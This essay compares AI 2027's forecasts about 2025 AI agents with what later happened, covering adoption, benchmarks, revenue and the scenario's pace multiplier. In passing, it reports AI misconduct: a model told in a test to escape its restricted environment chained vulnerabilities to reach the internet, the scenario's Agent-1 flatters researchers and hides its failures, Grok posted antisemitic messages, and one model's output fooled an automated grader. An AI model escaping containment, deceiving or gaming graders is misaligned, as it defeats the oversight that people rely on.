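# How AI 2027's predictions about AI agents in 2025 compared with what happened

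## What AI 2027 predicted for 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI progress written as a story, online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models (Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on) to speed up the research that leads to the next one. By December 2027, the story has reached superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and humans lose control of their AIs, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and keeps control.

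AI 2027 lists five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Eli Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, forecasts chip production and use. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the others' drafts to make them engaging. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026. Its correct predictions, including chip export controls and $100 million training runs, are a large part of why people took AI 2027 seriously. Some of its other predictions were wrong, including a wave of AI propaganda.

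Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to make predictions that people could later check. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and named predictive accuracy as their goal. Lifland gave a second motive in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that many people thought AI might take over, but hardly anyone had described how that would happen from start to finish in a way he found plausible.

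The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. The drafts drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of how the arrival of advanced AI might go) and comments from over 100 people. Much of the numerical content is outside the story, in footnotes, a side panel of figures that change as the reader scrolls, and research supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, AI goals and security. Lifland told AXRP that the team did much of the compute forecast early and used its numbers directly in the scenario. The timelines and takeoff supplements came later and mostly explain the team's reasoning, because changing the story's dates would have meant rewriting much of it.

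### A most likely year, with later medians

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have happened. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and the rest to later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but decades later.

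In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their mode, or most likely year, at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had already made the same point when the scenario came out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By his account, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the stretch in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. He wrote that they left the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying.

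The scenario's fast phase begins in March 2027 with the Superhuman Coder, which is roughly an AI that does an AI company's coding work better than its best engineers. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it much more precisely. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers (15,000 agents for a company with 500 engineers), and each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not include choosing which experiments to run. Takeoff is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, it lasts from March to December 2027, with an AI that outdoes humans at all AI research tasks arriving in August.

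Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. He started from two models. One extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can do and gave a median of 2027. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks, added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work, and gave 2028. He then moved his date later to account for factors the models leave out. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines supplement with Lifland but is not one of the scenario's five authors, predicted 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch predicted 2033. Alexander put his own median and those of the other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and this collective statement is the documented position for Larsen and Dean. Lifland's 2030 isn't strictly comparable with Kokotajlo's 2028, which is for the intelligence explosion that the coding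 milestone sets off.

Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". Taken literally, that means the authors expected reality to run slower than the story about four times in five. Their median forecasts can also be roughly converted into speeds. The story's Superhuman Coder arrives 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median of mid-2030 is 63 months after, which corresponds to progress at a bit under 0.4 of the story's speed. The median of Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which corresponds to about 0.7. When the authors graded 2025, they found progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace, close to what Kokotajlo's median already implied. These speeds are only rough, because the conversion assumes steady progress, whereas AI research accelerates in the story.

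Accurate predictions for 2025 would not support the scenario's predictions for 2027. AI 2027 called its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, because for those two years it mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Progress speeds up after that, when AI starts to accelerate its own development. Someone who rejects that later part entirely could still have agreed with most of the 2025 chapters.

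### The claims

The next table lists the claims about 2025 in the scenario and its supplements. Several entries use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix 500 real software issues so that hidden tests pass. In OSWorld, an agent performs everyday computer tasks on a real operating system. Training compute is given in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and stocks of chips are given in H100-equivalents, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. The compute figures come mainly from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Some financial figures and the starting score on SWE-bench come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project scored its own predictions. Footnote numbers follow the scenario's website.

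| Claim | Number | Due | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise computer-using agents as a "personal assistant"; few people use them | None | Mid-2025 | Main text | Descriptive |
| Computer-using agents improve on OSWorld | 65%, up from 38% | Mid-2025 | Footnote 9 | Measurable |
| Coding agents take instructions via Slack or Teams and make substantial changes alone | Hours or days saved, sometimes | Mid-2025 | Main text | Descriptive |
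| Coding agents improve on SWE-bench Verified | 85%, up from 72% | Mid-2025 | Footnote 10; start from AI Futures Project | Measurable |
| Research agents search the internet to answer a question | Half an hour | Mid-2025 | Main text | Descriptive |
| Agents are unreliable in practice, and users share stories of bungled tasks | None | Mid-2025 | Main text | Descriptive |
| The best agents are expensive | Hundreds of dollars a month | Mid-2025 | Main text, footnote 11 | Measurable; already true |
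| Many companies fit agents into their workflows | None | Mid-2025 | Main text, footnote 12 | Descriptive |
| OpenBrain's valuation | $500 billion, then $1 trillion | June 2025, then early 2026 | AI Futures Project; footnote to early 2026 | Measurable |
| OpenBrain's annualized revenue | $18 billion | End of 2025 | AI Futures Project | Measurable |
| World spending on AI datacenters | $400 billion | 2025 | Dean; footnote to early 2026 | Measurable |
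| World stock of AI chips | 18 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Dean | Measurable by estimate |
| World power demand of AI datacenters | 15 GW, up from 9 GW | 2025 | Dean | Measurable by estimate |
| OpenBrain's datacenter network | 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 2 GW, $100 billion spent | Late 2025 | Footnote 13 | Measurable by estimate |
| Largest training runs | Agent-0: 10^27 FLOP; Agent-1: 4 × 10^27 FLOP | May 2025; February 2026 | Dean | Measurable by estimate |
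| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Rising from 15 minutes | A curve from March 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic | Measurable |
| AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research | 1.5 times | Early 2026 | Main text | Estimate only |
| OpenBrain's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | Late 2025 | Main text | Estimate only |
| Models can hack well and could help bioweapon designers | None | Late 2025 | Main text | Descriptive |
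| Developers train models on text, then to follow instructions and a written specification | None | Late 2025 | Main text | Already true |

The authors' grading covers 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power, and comments separately on the prose.

Some of AI 2027's account of 2025 described what already existed when it was published. The mid-2025 chapter opens with the world's "first glimpse of AI agents" and three sentences later compares them with Operator, a computer-using agent that OpenAI had already released. The footnote on prices cites OpenAI's $200 monthly plan and the $500 that the coding agent Devin cost at the time of writing. AI Futures Project concedes that the account of how developers train models was true at publication and calls it an easy prediction. Counting these passages as correct predictions would make the scenario look better than it was.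 The claims that agents would remain unreliable and struggle to find users were riskier, but the scenario doesn't specify how reliable or widely used agents would have to be to prove them false.

The measurable claims are also ambiguous in places. The chapter heading "Mid-2025" gives no exact date, and because the forecast runs only a few months ahead, grading it at the end of June rather than the end of August changes the result considerably. OpenBrain is fictional, so graders have to choose a real company to measure. Dean assumed for the projections that OpenAI would lead, and the authors later used OpenAI to grade revenue and valuation.

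Revenue also has two meanings in these documents. Dean forecast that the leading company would take in $14 billion over the whole of 2025, up from about $4 billion in 2024. The $18 billion in the table is annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company grows this fast, its run rate in December is well above its revenue for the year, so anyone who compares OpenAI's actual run rate with the $14 billion will wrongly conclude that it beat the forecast.

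A footnote in the AI 2027 scenario predicted that datacenter investment would double to $400 billion during 2025. Dean's table also gives $400 billion, but as a rise from $270 billion, or about 50%. The dollar level is therefore safer to grade than the growth rate. Dean also gives two figures for the leading company's compute costs in 2025, $12.5 billion in one table and $16 billion in another.

*AI 2027* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Agent-0's training run would be fifty times as large, and Agent-1's two hundred times. Dean dated the Agent-0 run from October 2024 to May 2025, so most of it would already have happened when the scenario was published. The forecast was therefore partly a guess about what a company had already done in private, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to check it.

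Two entries have no single target for December 2025. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, supplied the starting value of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that the time horizon would double every 4.5 months, which gives about an hour by December if the rate stays constant. But Lifland also gave a 45% probability to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast therefore contains several possible curves, and a grader must choose one.

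The second is AI R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research progresses with AI help than without it. The scenario's 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments. The figure leaves out the gains from buying more chips, which AI 2027 estimated at about half of all AI progress. Both the starting value and the later one have to be estimated from surveys, experiments and judgement.

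### The pace multiplier

To compare a benchmark score with a valuation, the authors convert each result into a speed. AI Futures Project describes this "pace of progress" multiplier in words: 1 means that reality is on the scenario's schedule, 2 that it moves twice as fast, 0.5 half as fast. As a formula:

pace multiplier = scenario time needed to reach the observed level ÷ real time elapsed

Both times are counted from April 2025, when the scenario begins. If it takes three months to reach some level in the scenario and six in reality, the multiplier is 0.5.

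The authors keep their predictions and resolutions in a spreadsheet. The formula is a reconstruction from their verbal definition, so it is worth testing on values they have published. The easiest to test is valuation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches $500 billion in June 2025; OpenAI was at that figure in October. Depending on the days chosen within those months, the scenario time is 59 to 88 days and the real time is 181 to 211 days, which gives a multiplier between 0.28 and 0.49. Lifland's figure, from a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, is 44%, within that range.

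Revenue allows a tighter test. Lifland added in the same discussion that revenue and valuation average 80%, so revenue alone must be at about 116%. OpenAI's run rate reached roughly $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the story. The story's figure then climbs to $55 billion over 2026, and at a constant growth rate it would pass $20 billion about five weeks into the year. OpenAI therefore took nine months from publication to reach a level that the story reaches in nine months and five weeks, which gives a pace of 113%. That is a good match given how rounded the inputs are, but it doesn't establish how the authors fill in values between the story's dates for the other metrics.

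The formula compares levels, so a starting value that was set too high looks like slow progress. Suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.1 to 1.4 over some months, and in reality it rises from 0.8 to 1.1 (invented numbers again). The gain is 0.3 in both cases, but the multiplier is zero because the world has only just reached the level at which the story began. Something close to this happened with uplift, which the authors scored at 17%. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the slope was about what they had expected, but the whole line was lower than they had believed in April 2025.

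## Scoring the description of unreliable, expensive agents

AI 2027 made much of its forecast for 2025 in prose, without numbers. In February 2026, AI Futures Project went through this prose passage by passage, wrote a sentence or two on most of it and concluded that most of the predictions were on pace. It did not give these verdicts a multiplier or include them in the 65% figure. They are harder to check than a benchmark score because AI 2027 seldom specifies what would have made a description false, so a grader has to work that out for each claim.

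### Personal assistants with few users

In AI 2027, companies in mid-2025 advertise computer-using agents as a "personal assistant" that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and asks the user to confirm purchases. The agents are better than OpenAI's Operator, but they "struggle to get widespread usage".

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which closely matched the description. It carried out tasks on a computer for subscribers, such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party. AI Futures Project graded the passage as correct. As evidence for the prediction about advertising, it cited an animation at the top of OpenAI's release post showing the agent booking a trip on Expedia. It agreed that such agents had struggled to find users, but gave no figures.

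The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* reports that ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT and using it each week. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI missed its goal of getting 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. It also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion. The usage figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the product, who thought people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* repeats the figures and adds that the agent had problems with speed, reliability and security.

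AI 2027 sets no threshold for "struggle," and four million paying users around launch would count as a success for many products. OpenAI's own goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users is a better standard. About 680 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the goal meant 68 million users. The agent peaked at 0.6%, so the prediction was right by that standard.

The score also depends on the date. In a comment on wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Lifland explained that by "mid-2025" he had meant the end of August, and that he had never made this clear. ChatGPT agent had launched only weeks before then, and most of the known collapse may have come later. Someone who graded the claim at the end of August and looked only at paying users could reasonably have marked it wrong.

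This prediction also deserves some credit because it went against industry forecasts. At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected that year's agents to join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the forecasts it evaluated about 2025 had overestimated AI. One person had predicted that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also expected striking progress and still forecast a disappointing year for consumer agents.

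OpenAI later found a large audience for agents by starting with programming. Its coding agent Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, and more than a million people were using it for work other than software, according to company counts reported by The Next Web (2026). The weekly total was twice ChatGPT agent's peak about a year earlier.

### Unreliability, and one attempt to measure it

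The scenario describes the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". It adds that Twitter is full of stories about tasks that agents bungled in funny ways. AI Futures Project called this description broadly accurate and thought that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it had expected, but it cited no measurement. Funny stories are weak evidence of unreliability, because a product that fails one time in a hundred will still produce thousands of them if millions of people use it.

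*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues in October 2025, reports a more careful test. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files the freelancer worked from, and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

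An agent receives the brief, the files and a list of the file formats that the graders can open. Human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned work, which means it has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Projects earn no partial credit, so an agent that does nine tenths of every project well would score zero.

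The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 2.1% and GPT-5 on 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time. This is limited evidence that the grading was reliable. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would also agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. But the pass rates are so low that agents would still fail most projects even if a fair number of the grading decisions were wrong.

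These results show that agents in 2025 could rarely complete a professional's project. They only indirectly support the scenario's claim that agents were unreliable, because that claim was about everyday tasks. An unreliable agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at a task within its abilities, such as adding up expenses, and the Remote Labor Index contains few tasks that simple. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require talking to people, as well as back-end software development, which was among the work that suited agents best, because graders couldn't easily check it on their web platform.

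Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1% for Fable 5. Clark dates the update to July 2026.

Better models explain only part of this rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the setup. The newer agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The default budget was $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150.

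The Center for AI Safety's examples fit the scenario's phrase about cherry-picked examples rather well. One brief asked for a floor plan, furniture layout options and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. An automated judge that the researchers tested seems to have been easy to fool in this way. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.25%.

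The researchers also found that agents were no worse at projects that took humans longer. Agents could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The same agent can therefore look excellent or hopeless depending on the task chosen for a demonstration.

High scores on this benchmark would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for that. The claim that agents were unreliable in 2025, however, seems correct, since even Fable 5, which came many months later and had a better setup, failed about five projects in six.

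### Prices, and the "many companies"

The scenario predicted that the best performance would cost "hundreds of dollars a month". This was already true on the day of publication, given the $200 and $500 plans that Kokotajlo and colleagues cited in a footnote. It would have become false only if prices for the best agents had fallen below $100 or risen into the thousands within a few months. AI Futures Project graded the passage containing this prediction as broadly accurate, but didn't cite any prices from later in 2025.

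Whether OpenAI's $200 monthly plan was expensive also depends on how often the agent succeeded. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 too, so an agent that completed one such project a month would have paid for itself. At 2025 success rates, a subscriber would have had to try about 40 projects to get one acceptable result. According to the same footnote, the price of any fixed level of ability was falling about 50-fold a year, so the prediction applied only to the best agents available at a given time.

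The passage ends with the claim that "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows". This could hardly have turned out false, because AI 2027 doesn't define "many" and a trial in one department would count as finding a way. A footnote gives one example, the workplace search tool Glean, which was already on sale. AI Futures Project offered no evidence for its verdict on this claim, though it needed little.

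Together with the claim about struggling assistants, this sentence fits almost any level of adoption, because slow adoption would count as assistants struggling and fast adoption as many companies fitting agents in. Altman's forecast about the output of companies was also vague, but it would at least have been wrong if companies had produced nothing different because of agents.

### Coding agents as employees

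AI 2027 predicted that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees". Coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat tools Slack or Teams and make substantial code changes on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". AI Futures Project judged this fairly accurate. Its main evidence was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed $500 million in annualized revenue by 2 September 2025 and whose usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

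The $500 million in revenue is good evidence that programmers wanted the product, but weaker evidence that they treated it like an employee, because a tool that only completes lines of code could earn as much. The claim is about autonomy, and to assess that, AI Futures Project relied on its impression that people were using agents more and more autonomously. It conceded that use through Slack or Teams hadn't been especially large, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct.

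This is a reasonable reading of the passage but a generous way to grade it. The one checkable detail was wrong, and the graders upheld the claim by falling back on a more general version of it. That version wasn't very bold either. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that coding agents would move towards functioning like Devin, a product customers could already buy, so Kokotajlo and colleagues were predicting that other companies' agents would become more like it.

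The word "sometimes" makes the rest of the sentence hard to disprove. METR's randomised trial found that open-source developers took longer on average with AI tools from early 2025, but some of them may still have saved hours on particular tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much bolder forecast in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false in the relevant sense, but noted that counting lines might give a different answer. AI 2027's description has held up better than Amodei's forecast, mostly because it was a weaker claim.

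The scenario also has research agents that "spend half an hour scouring the Internet" to answer a question. AI Futures Project included this in the same favourable verdict without discussing it separately. The description was already accurate when the scenario was published, because OpenAI had released deep research, which took up to half an hour per question, in February 2025.

### The size of the leader's lead

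In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025. AI Futures Project now puts the gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. This is the clearest miss in the descriptive part of the scenario. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a narrowing gap, in a section titled "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier".

A reader commenting on the grading objected that AI Futures Project didn't name the leading company, and that different companies were ahead in different areas. If one company is ahead in coding and another in something else, the new estimate's single number of months doesn't describe the situation very well.

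A company's lead in released products can also differ from its internal lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain has finished training Agent-1 by late 2025 but hasn't released it. By early 2026 several rivals have caught up with Agent-0, its public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Outsiders who compared public models would have underestimated its lead all along. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this point about China in a footnote. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but they thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

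A hidden lead of several months in late 2025 is therefore possible, but only if companies held back their best models for long periods, which the same reader doubted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the reader guessed that Anthropic didn't yet have Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.5.

The pace multiplier can't measure this mistake, since a closer race is neither faster nor slower than the scenario, but the mistake still matters for the plot. In the scenario's October 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and the main argument against stopping is that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. If several American companies are that close to each other, the same argument applies within the United States, and it applied two years earlier than in the story.

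### Agent-1's skills

AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". AI Futures Project found that by the end of 2025 AIs were helping a lot with coding but much less with other parts of AI research, and added that it had never predicted they would be great at all of it. That defence is consistent with the wording. The scenario also describes Agent-1 as bad at simple tasks that take many steps, and compares it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. But "great at helping" could describe anything from a better search tool to a machine that designs experiments, so the sentence is hard to grade without the scenario's separate estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

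AI 2027 also predicted that companies would no longer really finish training a model, because they would update it frequently. AI Futures Project thought this was right, since GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one underlying model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed that. One reader would have given the prediction a B or B-minus because he took "frequently" to mean that a model would learn from the news every day or week. The scenario does describe daily updates, but only for Agent-2 in January 2027, so AI Futures Project's more modest reading is the better one.

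In AI 2027, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker". The AI Futures Project wrote that AIs seemed very strong at helping human hackers, but that it was unclear how good they were on their own.

Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own, in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, researchers told the model to try to escape a restricted environment. It combined four vulnerabilities, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Anthropic's security team attributed these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, the mechanism the scenario had described.

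Whether the prediction came true late or early depends on which part of the scenario is compared with Mythos. FutureSearch uses the sentence about Agent-1 in late 2025, which makes Mythos several months late. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, uses Agent-2 in early 2027 and concludes that Mythos arrived about a year early. But the chapter on Agent-2 describes a more specific ability, to break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. FutureSearch thinks Mythos hasn't reached that level. If so, Mythos is better evidence for the mechanism than for progress ahead of schedule.

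The scenario also predicted that Agent-1 "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". AI Futures Project considered this on track because OpenAI had raised its assessment of biological capability to "High" and Anthropic had moved to its ASL-3 safety level. These are the companies' own categories, which trigger stronger safeguards. They show the companies took the danger seriously, but they don't measure how much a terrorist would gain.

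Taylor graded a similar forecast as likely false. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had written that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, would probably arrive in 2025, and Taylor saw no strong indication that it had. Brundage set a higher bar than "substantial help", which may explain some of the difference between the grades. But the graders also required different evidence, as AI Futures Project accepted a company's warning while Taylor wanted positive evidence of the capability. Until someone measures how much AI helps people without expert training, "unresolved" is a more accurate grade than "on track".

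### Sycophancy and extreme incidents

AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as "often sycophantic", meaning it tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few rigged demonstrations it also lies more seriously, such as by hiding evidence that it failed at a task. AI Futures Project quoted these sentences in its grading but gave no verdict on them. They would be easy to confirm and hard to refute, because "often" specifies no frequency and researchers can produce a few rigged demonstrations whenever they try. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a milder example from ordinary work, although it dates from 2026 and nobody has shown that the model was trying to deceive.

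AI 2027 then makes a much bolder claim, that in real use "there are no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its two examples of such incidents are Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. One comparable incident would refute the claim.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project accepts that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents and calls it a potential counterexample. It also points to a footnote in the original scenario that limits the claim to behaviour users hadn't prompted or encouraged. It considers Grok's behaviour partly prompted and partly autonomous, so it is unsure how far the episode counts against the claim.

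The footnote is a legitimate defence because AI 2027 included it with the prediction. Without it, anyone could have refuted the claim by coaxing a chatbot into saying something terrible. But it covers only the behaviour that users caused. If some of the behaviour was autonomous, as AI Futures Project believes, an extreme incident did occur that prompting doesn't fully explain. The prediction also can't be defended on the grounds that xAI wasn't the leading company, since the scenario's own examples come from Google and Microsoft. The prediction was probably wrong, and "potential counterexample" is a lenient description.

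### Which claims could have failed

In July 2025, wingspan objected to giving AI 2027 credit for its prose. A tracker showed the scenario's predictions as 100% accurate so far, but wingspan argued that it counted predictions that were obvious, very general or already true at publication, and preferred to look only at the two benchmark forecasts. Lifland replied that he mostly agreed with the post.

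wingspan's objection is right about several of the claims, but not all of them. The table sorts them by what it would have taken to prove them wrong.

| Claim | What would have refuted it | Risk of being wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants struggle to find users | Wide use, such as OpenAI meeting its 10% goal | Some | Right |
| Agents are unreliable | Agents that seldom fail at everyday tasks | Little | Right |
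| The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | A sharp change in prices within months | Almost none; already true | No sign of a change |
| Many companies use agents | Almost nothing | Almost none | Right |
| Coding agents work more like employees | Agents that still need step-by-step instructions | Some | Right in general, wrong about Slack and Teams |
| Research agents work for half an hour | Withdrawal of existing products | Almost none; already true | Right |
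| The leader is 3–9 months ahead | A smaller or larger lead | High | Wrong |
| Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research | No real help with coding | Little | Right for coding |
| Agent-1 is a good hacker | Models that hardly help hackers | Some | Right with human help, unclear alone |
| Agent-1 could help bioweapon designers | Trials that find no substantial help | High | Unresolved |
| Agent-1 is often sycophantic | Models that seldom flatter | Little | Not graded |
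| No more extreme incidents | One extreme, unprompted incident | High | Probably wrong |

The three claims that were easiest to refute did worst. One was wrong, one was probably wrong, and the one about bioweapons is still unsettled. Most of the claims that succeeded were vague or already true. The best exception is the forecast of weak demand for personal assistants, because well-informed people expected strong demand and the forecast can be checked against OpenAI's own target.

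The successful predictions also don't show that AI was "on pace" with the scenario. If AI had progressed at half the scenario's speed in 2025, agents would still have been unreliable, and consumers would have had even less reason to use them. These predictions do count against the idea that AI progressed much faster than the scenario, as it would have done if Altman had been right about agents joining the workforce. The growing autonomy of coding agents is better evidence that AI kept up with the scenario, because it might not have happened if progress had been slower.

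*AI 2027 Tracker* shows how much the treatment of vague claims can affect an overall score. Its 53 predictions extend beyond 2025. It marks 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total. That share rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too.

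According to the tracker, most predictions about capabilities are running late, while those about safety, security and government are on time or early, so the risks seem to be arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Mythos gives this idea some support. But many of the capability predictions have numbers and dates, and many of the others are prose. A benchmark forecast of 85% is wrong if the score is 74.5%, whereas a grader can match a sentence about hacking or politics to whichever event fits it best. That difference may explain some of the pattern.

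## Scoring the benchmark forecasts

In its chapter on mid-2025, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and computer-using agents would reach 65% on OSWorld. Lifland's deadline for both was the end of August 2025. Agents passed 65% on OSWorld about a month late and didn't pass 85% on SWE-bench Verified until 2026. How slow progress looks compared with the forecasts depends on how many attempts an agent gets and which score the grader takes as the starting point.

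### How the two tests work

The problems in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should keep passing, which catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

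According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original 2023 collection had many faulty problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to have one right answer. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, kept 500, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

In OSWorld, an agent gets a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and an instruction such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." It controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python commands. When it stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the right final state, however the agent got there. About 8% of tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to recognise this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that most tasks are simple. The median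 task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 12% take more than 20.

*OSWorld*, the paper that introduced the benchmark in 2024, describes 369 tasks, though most graders leave out eight that need Google Drive. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. AI 2027's forecast of 65% meant that agents would almost match an ordinary computer user on short everyday jobs.

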